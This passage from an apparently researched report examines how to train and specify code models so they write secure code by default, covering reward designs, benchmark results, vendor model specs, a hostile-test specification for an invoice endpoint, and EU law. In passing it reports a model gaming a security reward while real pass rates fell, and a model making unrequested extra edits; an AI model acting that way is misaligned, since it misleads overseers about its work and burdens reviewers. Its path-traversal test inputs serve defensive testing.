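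A correctly formatted answer gets $r_{\text{format}} = 1$. The vulnerability score $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the earlier answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The similarity score $r_{\text{sim}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program's structure matches that of the earlier answer.

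The invoice endpoint shows how this works. Suppose the model's earlier answer was the short version, which has five lines. A compact repair adds an ownership check in two:

```python
if not Invoice.query.filter_by(filename=name, customer_id=current_user.id).first():
    abort(404)
```

The similarity values for the two repaired versions below are invented, and the example assumes that the reward model judges every answer correctly.

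| Answer | Lines | $r_{\text{sim}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short endpoint, unchanged | 5 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Short endpoint with the two-line check | 7 | 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3 |
| Long endpoint with both checks | 13 | 0.4 | 1 + 2 − 2 − 5.6 = −4.6 |

The reward gives the small repair a very high score and the empty answer a low one. But it gives the most careful version an even lower score than the empty answer, because that version is 160% longer than the original. Most programs are longer than five lines, so the same checks would usually add a smaller percentage. Still, the secure solutions to the 255 Python tasks from Wang, Cao and colleagues were 78% longer on average than the insecure ones, well over SecCoderX's limit.

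To measure the result, the team used the Effective Safety Rate (ESR), which counts a secure program only to the extent that it works:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if program $i$ is secure and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is a functionality score between 0 and 1. On CWEval, $f_i$ is the share of tests the program passes. CyberSecEval has no such tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each program instead. A secure program that passes half its tests adds 0.5 to the sum but would add nothing to a joint pass rate.

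| ESR, average of two benchmarks | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 17.2% | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.2% | 20.5% | 35.8% |

ProSec, an earlier method, uses preference training on synthetic examples. Both older methods lowered the ESR of every model, while SecCoderX raised it. The reported gain of about 10% is relative to the starting score, and the increase is 2 to 3.5 percentage points. On CWEval alone, which uses tests to score whether the code works, the ESR rose by 3.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.4 for the larger, but fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama.

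The comparison with ProSec also depends on who ran it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProSec lowered the larger Qwen model's HumanEval+ score from 80% to 60%. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, ProSec raised the HumanEval+ score slightly and the joint pass rate on CWEval's Python tasks from 48% to 56%, higher than PurpCode's. Each team was comparing its own method with a rival's, and the models differed, so neither result settles how much ProSec reduces the code's functional correctness.

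SecCoderX doesn't completely avoid the trade-off between security and functionality. When the team removed the similarity score from the reward, the larger Qwen model's code became 2 points more secure and 5.6 points less functional. Its ESR hardly changed.

### Rewards from running the code

A model can still exploit the security part of a reward that also tests whether the code works. Le and colleagues trained two Qwen coding models with rewards that combined ordinary tests with a security score. When the score came only from a static analyser or a learned reward model, much less of the improvement carried over to the joint pass rate on new tasks. In the smaller model, the joint pass rate eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The team's own security score, which relies on running the code, was harder to exploit, and averaging it with either of the other scores made those harder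 to exploit too.

For coding agents, *SecureVibe* (2026) proposes a reward based on functional and security tests. An agent gets 0.5 if its code passes only the functional tests and 1 if it passes both. Code that fails both gets −0.5, and an agent that produces no usable change gets −0.75 or −1. Training then compares each attempt with others at the same task, usually by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The effect of the 0.5 reward for working but insecure code therefore depends on how the other attempts scored.

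Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. If four fail both sets of tests and four work but are insecure, the insecure ones score +1, and training makes them more likely. If seven work but are insecure and one is also secure, the insecure ones score about −0.4 and the secure one about +2.6. If all eight work and none is secure, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. The reward can therefore make secure code more likely only if the agent already writes it some of the time.

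*SecureVibe* also describes a way to provide the missing examples, using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher is given the request along with security instructions and hints about the flaw. The student is given only the ordinary request and learns to imitate the teacher. If this works, the model writes secure code without the reminder it previously needed.

### Does training beat choosing the best of several answers?

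The results are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, tests and baselines. Kadam's October 2026 review therefore retested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 29 aim to improve security, and the rest aim to improve readability or efficiency.

The main competing method was again repeated sampling, here with about four answers per task. A program discarded answers that failed the task's examples, and static analysers helped pick the best of the rest.

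Only one of the 66 techniques, CodeChain, beat repeated sampling by more than the margin of error on the main measure for its goal. CodeChain aims to improve readability, not security. With 66 comparisons, one or two such wins could easily occur by chance. Another 22 techniques did worse, and the differences for the remaining 43 were within the margin of error.

Of the 29 security techniques, 23 triggered fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's detector than repeated sampling did, but only six had a higher joint pass rate on CWEval. Some of these differences are too small to be reliable. Kadam also cites a study by Tessa and colleagues in which static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure answers didn't work.

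A separate experiment in the review shows the effect of training more directly. Kadam trained two Gemma models by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passed tests and had no analyser findings, then let the trained models write four answers as well.

| | Gemma 4 31B, analyser finds a security issue | Gemma 4 31B, functional and secure | Gemma 4 26B, analyser finds a security issue | Gemma 4 26B, functional and secure |
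|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44.8% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 50.4% |
| Trained, then best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 28.9% | 53.2% |

Training clearly reduced the analyser's findings, even compared with the best of four answers from the untrained model. The joint pass rates rose by only one to three points, well within the margin of error of seven to eight points, although a modest real improvement is still possible.

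The trained models kept their general programming ability on new problems. The larger model lost about eight points on HumanEval+, which is probably in its pretraining data. On programming contests held after its training data ended, it scored 28.1%, compared with 27.7% before. Those results can't rule out a loss of a few points, but they show no sign of a large one.

Training may still be useful for secure defaults, even though repeated sampling did better. Repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged and works only if somebody sets up the analysers and pays for the extra answers. Most of the training methods need one call per task, so they could help a user who asks once and accepts the first answer. The ten training techniques include methods for goals other than security, and three of the ten did better on every measure of their goal than an alternative that used less compute and chose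 between two answers. Kadam also trained only a small set of added parameters, and a company that includes security throughout a model's training might see a larger benefit.

### What AI companies do

It is harder to tell how much of this training AI companies do with the models they sell. The Qwen Team's security tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next resemble the joint rewards above, but they apparently ask for security, which SafeCoder's requests don't.

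General safety training doesn't seem to be a substitute for training models to write secure code. Liu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, whose developers emphasise safety, alongside Qwen3-32B, for which they found no documented safety training. All three received the same safety instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini responded safely to more than 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but only 64% and 68% of their code, respectively, passed CodeQL's check on CodeLMSec, compared with 78% of Qwen3-32B's. Refusing to help attackers and writing secure code appear to be largely separate skills, so a company's model could do well on the first without having been trained for the second.

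## How should an unstated requirement such as security be specified?

Before developers can train a model to add protections users didn't request, someone has to decide which ones belong in the answer. This is difficult because users want some protections they don't mention, but not every possible one. For example, a page where customers download invoices needs to check that each invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The page could also have rate limiting, a virus scan of each PDF, encrypted storage and a log of every download, but few people who ask for such a page want all of that in the reply.

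### Should a model add protections nobody asked for?

One position is that any competent answer handles untrusted input safely. Someone who hires an electrician to fit a socket doesn't ask for an earth wire but expects one. Users who have never heard of path traversal can't ask for a path check, whereas those who know about it can tell the model to skip the check. Leaving it out by default therefore hurts the people least able to notice that it's missing. It also hurts the customers whose invoices leak, who had no say in the request.

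The opposing position is that unrequested code creates problems. Contieri (2026), in *AI Coding Tip 042*, describes asking an AI model to fix one validation rule. The model fixes it, but also renames three variables, changes two unrelated rules and rewrites a class. A reviewer then has to find the requested change among the extras, and there is no specification or test to catch a bug in them. Contieri advises rejecting any change that goes beyond the request and handling the extras separately.

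Other evidence supports this concern about bloat. Kadam cites a study in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Kadam also describes a review by Sun and colleagues, which found that researchers emphasise security, efficiency and maintainability, while practitioners prioritise code that is easy to read and maintain. The developers in Mittal and colleagues' study expected edits to be precise, and one preferred a less robust edit.

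Defensive code can also hide errors:

```python
try:
    total = sum(float(line) for line in open("totals.txt"))
except Exception:
    total = 0
```

This looks careful, but if the user misspells the file name, the program reports a total of zero instead of an error. In a prototype, a crash would be more useful.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Contieri objects to changes outside the requested feature, but an ownership check is part of the new endpoint. The `try` block guards against ordinary failures, not attacks. One of Contieri's points does apply to security, though. If a model adds a protection nobody asked for and writes no test for it, another developer may later delete it as clutter.

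The harder disagreement is about prototypes. A user trying out an idea may reasonably want the shortest code that works, and adding checks overrides that choice. But prototypes sometimes go online without anyone revisiting the code, and the model's input usually doesn't show whether this one will.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Such a situation arises when a user asks for an invoice page without specifying who may see which invoice.

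Two of the five core values in the new Model Spec, minimising harm and care, support adding the ownership check. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the people affected, following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. The portal's customers are among the people affected, and checking who owns a record is an ordinary professional norm in web programming.

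The value of human agency also limits how far the model should go beyond a user's instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage arguing that a model that follows instructions only literally, or pursues immediate approval, fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should point out overlooked consequences and let the user decide, asking for clarification or offering a safer alternative where needed.

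Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, which users can't override, to a level where they can. Mowshowitz regrets that change and also argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An unstated access rule is often a difficult case, because the model has to weigh a likely but unconfirmed policy against the user's wish for a working page.

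Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026 as a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies want similar things on unstated requirements. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect standards that users expect but don't state. The constitution's example is keeping to the programming language the user is already using.

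Two of the constitution's other coding examples are closer to security. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. If it can't find a proper way to make failing tests pass, it should tell the user instead of writing code that only satisfies the tests. Anthropic also asks Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, including by doing careful work even if nobody will check it. This standard describes a secure default fairly well, though the constitution doesn't list specific protections.

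Neither document shows how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec and is testing new ways to train them on it. General principles also don't give a grader enough detail to reward the right invoice endpoint, so someone has to write down what the endpoint must do.

### A specification for the invoice endpoint

The endpoint must meet three protective requirements. Each has a hostile test that either imitates an attack or creates the conditions an attacker would look for.

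| Requirement | Hostile test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can download only their own invoices | Log in as one customer and request another customer's `invoice-1042.pdf` | "Not found", and no part of the PDF |
| The server sends only files inside the invoice folder | Add a database entry for the customer with the file name `../../etc/passwd`, then request that file | "Not found", and no part of the file |
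| Error messages reveal nothing about the server or other customers | Delete the PDF behind one of the customer's own invoices, then request it | The same "not found" page as for an invoice that never existed |

The second test needs the bad database entry. Without it, the ownership lookup alone would stop the attack, and the endpoint would pass even if it had no path check.

The third test catches a problem in the careful, 13-line endpoint from the beginning of this report. If the database lists an invoice but the PDF is missing, the request passes both checks and then fails when the endpoint tries to send the file. Flask, the Python web framework in the example, responds with a server error instead of "not found". If a developer has left Flask's debugging mode on, the error page also shows the file's full path on the server.

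The specification also settles a choice that reasonable programmers could make differently. An endpoint that returns "access denied" keeps the contents of invoice 1042 private but reveals that the invoice exists. Unless the specification requires the same error page for forbidden and missing invoices, a test that accepts only "not found" would reject a defensible answer. Many of the SusVibes security tests had a similar problem.

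The requirements describe results and leave the method open. Wang and colleagues wrote their programming requests the same way, for example by asking for bold text without naming the HTML tag. A specification that required a call to `os.path.commonpath` would rule out other safe ways to confine the path.

The suite has to keep the obvious test, in which a customer downloads their own invoice, because an endpoint that always returned "not found" would pass all the other tests.

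### When to add a protection, mention it or ask

A table of requirements works for one endpoint, but a model also needs a rule for requests that nobody has specified in advance. The rule proposed below depends mainly on who controls the program's input and whether a legitimate user would notice the protection.

The model should add a protection without comment if the input can come from someone other than the person running the program and the protection doesn't interfere with legitimate use. The path check and the plain error message both qualify. No customer needs a file from outside the invoice folder, so the user has nothing to decide.

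The model should ask the user when a protection depends on a policy that it can't find in the request or the project, and a wrong guess would expose data or lock people out. Suppose a user asks for a portal page that displays invoices. If the portal's database already links each invoice to a customer, and the request says the page is for customers, the model has enough information to add a check that customers can open only their own invoices. If the project contains only a folder of PDFs, the model should ask how to tell which customer each one belongs to. If the page might be for accounting staff, the model should ask who will use it.

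An agent that is working unattended and has nobody to ask should choose the stricter reading and state the assumption in its final message, because an accountant who can't open an invoice will complain the same day, while a leak can go unnoticed for months. The drawback is that the feature may seem broken when the user first tries it.

When a protection such as rate limiting usually belongs elsewhere or would be a project of its own, the model should only mention, in one sentence, that it is missing. In Mittal and colleagues' data on coding chats, developers preferred shorter explanations than the LLM judges did, so a long list of warnings after every answer would probably annoy users, and they might stop reading it.

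If the user declines a protection, the model should generally leave it out, but if other people's data are at risk, it should first explain the danger once.

The rule gives a very different result for a throwaway script. Suppose a user wants to copy one invoice at a time from a folder on their own laptop:

```python
import shutil, sys
shutil.copy("/srv/invoices/" + sys.argv[1], ".")
```

The script takes a file name from the command line and copies that file into the current folder. It joins the name to the path without checking it, as the insecure endpoint did, but this is harmless because a user who types `../../etc/passwd` only gets a copy of a file they could already read. An ownership check would be pointless because nobody logs in, and a path check might stop the user from reaching an archive in the next folder. The error message should show the full path to help the user find the mistake.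 None of the three requirements applies here, and the model doesn't need to mention them.

However, the word "throwaway" isn't enough to decide this. If the script took its file names from incoming emails, strangers would control the input and the path check would be necessary again. The check would also be necessary if the script ran with more privileges than the person who supplies the name. Even a short-lived script can run an attacker's code on its first run if it loads a pickle file from the internet.

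### Where to write the requirement

A company or programmer can specify a requirement in several places. A requirement included in the model's training affects every user, while the others apply only in projects where somebody has set them up.

**Grading rubrics.** A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular request must contain, so that a human or automated grader can check for it. On the company's alignment blog, researchers at OpenAI describe writing prompts to test each part of the Model Spec and having a grader model decide whether the answers complied. Adding a short rubric about the central point of each prompt made the grading more accurate, even though the Spec alone should in theory have been enough. One rubric stated that an ideal response contained a single haiku and nothing else. A rubric for the invoice request could be just as short: "An ideal response sends an invoice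 only to the customer it belongs to."

The AI company does the extra work, which OpenAI's researchers describe as small. They wrote the prompts and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. The user's request stays the same, so a model trained with such rubrics would learn to add the security check even when the user doesn't mention it.

The effect of telling graders to judge security depends on the grader. In the CodePrefBench experiment, this instruction made two small LLM judges clearly more accurate, but human developers who knew they were judging security still saw no difference between most of the pairs. People would probably do better with a guideline that names the missing check than with one that asks whether the code is secure. A rubric also won't cover flaws its author didn't think of, and a reassuring comment in the code may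 mislead the grader.

**Hidden tests with hostile inputs.** Training can reward a model for passing tests like the three for the invoice endpoint without the request mentioning them. The tests check what the code does, so comments don't affect the results, and Le and colleagues found that a security score based on running the code was harder to exploit than the alternatives. Kadam's review supports keeping the ordinary tests too. When models revised their code in response to a static analyser's warnings, the code mostly kept working only if it also had to pass tests or a similar check.

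Hostile tests are much more work than a rubric for the people who build the training tasks, because they need a running application, two customer accounts and a database with the right entries. The tests also miss flaws that don't change the program's behaviour, such as a short encryption key.

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions in the project before they start work. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published advice on writing these files, *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions*. Its sample instructions include validating user input, using placeholders in database queries and keeping passwords out of the code. The guide also recommends having the model review and improve its own answer, and says that developers remain responsible for the result.

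The project's developers have to write and maintain the instruction file, and its text takes up part of the model's input on every request. Flood's "security skill", a similar set of instructions, raised GPT-5.4's security score in Codex by about five points, though some of that gain could be due to chance. The one-sentence reminder in Wu and colleagues' tests had a larger effect, and an instruction file could add that sentence to every request.

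The benefit may not last as a project grows. Kadam describes an experiment in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Instructions to write good code made the code cleaner at the start, but it then deteriorated just as fast as it did without them. The experiment measured verbosity and structure, so the result may not apply to security.

These files are probably most useful for rules that a model can't guess. "Every page that returns a customer's record must check the customer's ID" gives an agent more information about this portal than a general request to follow best practices. But instruction files don't help beginners who have never heard of them, and beginners are the users who most need secure defaults.

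**Frameworks with safe defaults.** A framework can make the safe way of writing a feature the easiest one. Flask has a function for sending files from a folder that rejects names leading outside it and returns "not found" if the file is missing. With it, the whole endpoint becomes:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/download")
@login_required
def download_invoice():
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
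        filename=request.args["file"], customer_id=current_user.id).first_or_404()
    return send_from_directory("/srv/invoices", invoice.filename)
```

This version should pass all three hostile tests and has six lines, compared with five for the insecure version and 13 for the careful one. A rater who prefers short code would have little reason to mark it down, so training on approval should discourage the protection less. Its one drawback is that, unlike the 13-line version, it doesn't check whether a file in the folder is a link to a file somewhere else.

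The framework's maintainers do most of the work, and they do it once for everyone who uses the function. Teams with older code also have to update it to use the function. Evidence from programming languages suggests the effect can be large. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more new code in languages that prevent such flaws. Other changes to Android may have contributed, and the figures aren't specific to AI-written code.

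Frameworks can't supply a policy that nobody has stated. Flask can keep a file path inside a folder because the code gives the folder's location, but it has no record of which customer owns which file. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can enforce an ownership rule on every query once a developer has defined it. That rule still wouldn't protect the original five-line endpoint, which reads the folder directly without querying the database.

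### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Companies that sell software in the European Union will soon have a legal reason to specify some of these protections. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply these products with a "secure by default configuration" where a cybersecurity risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. Users must be able to reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product.

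A configuration is a product's settings, such as whether it comes with a standard password. The missing ownership check is a fault in the code, so other parts of the annex fit it better. Under those parts, manufacturers must protect their products from unauthorised access with appropriate controls and may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to comply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents started on 11 September 2026. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

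The duties fall on the manufacturer, whether a person or an AI model wrote the code, so a company that sells invoice software can't defend a missing check by saying that nobody asked the model for one. A company that only runs a portal on its own website is usually outside the Cyber Resilience Act, unless the portal is the remote part of a product it sells, such as a phone app that can't show invoices without it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires that company to secure its customers' personal data. The laptop script is also outside the Act, because its author doesn't supply it to anyone as part of a business.
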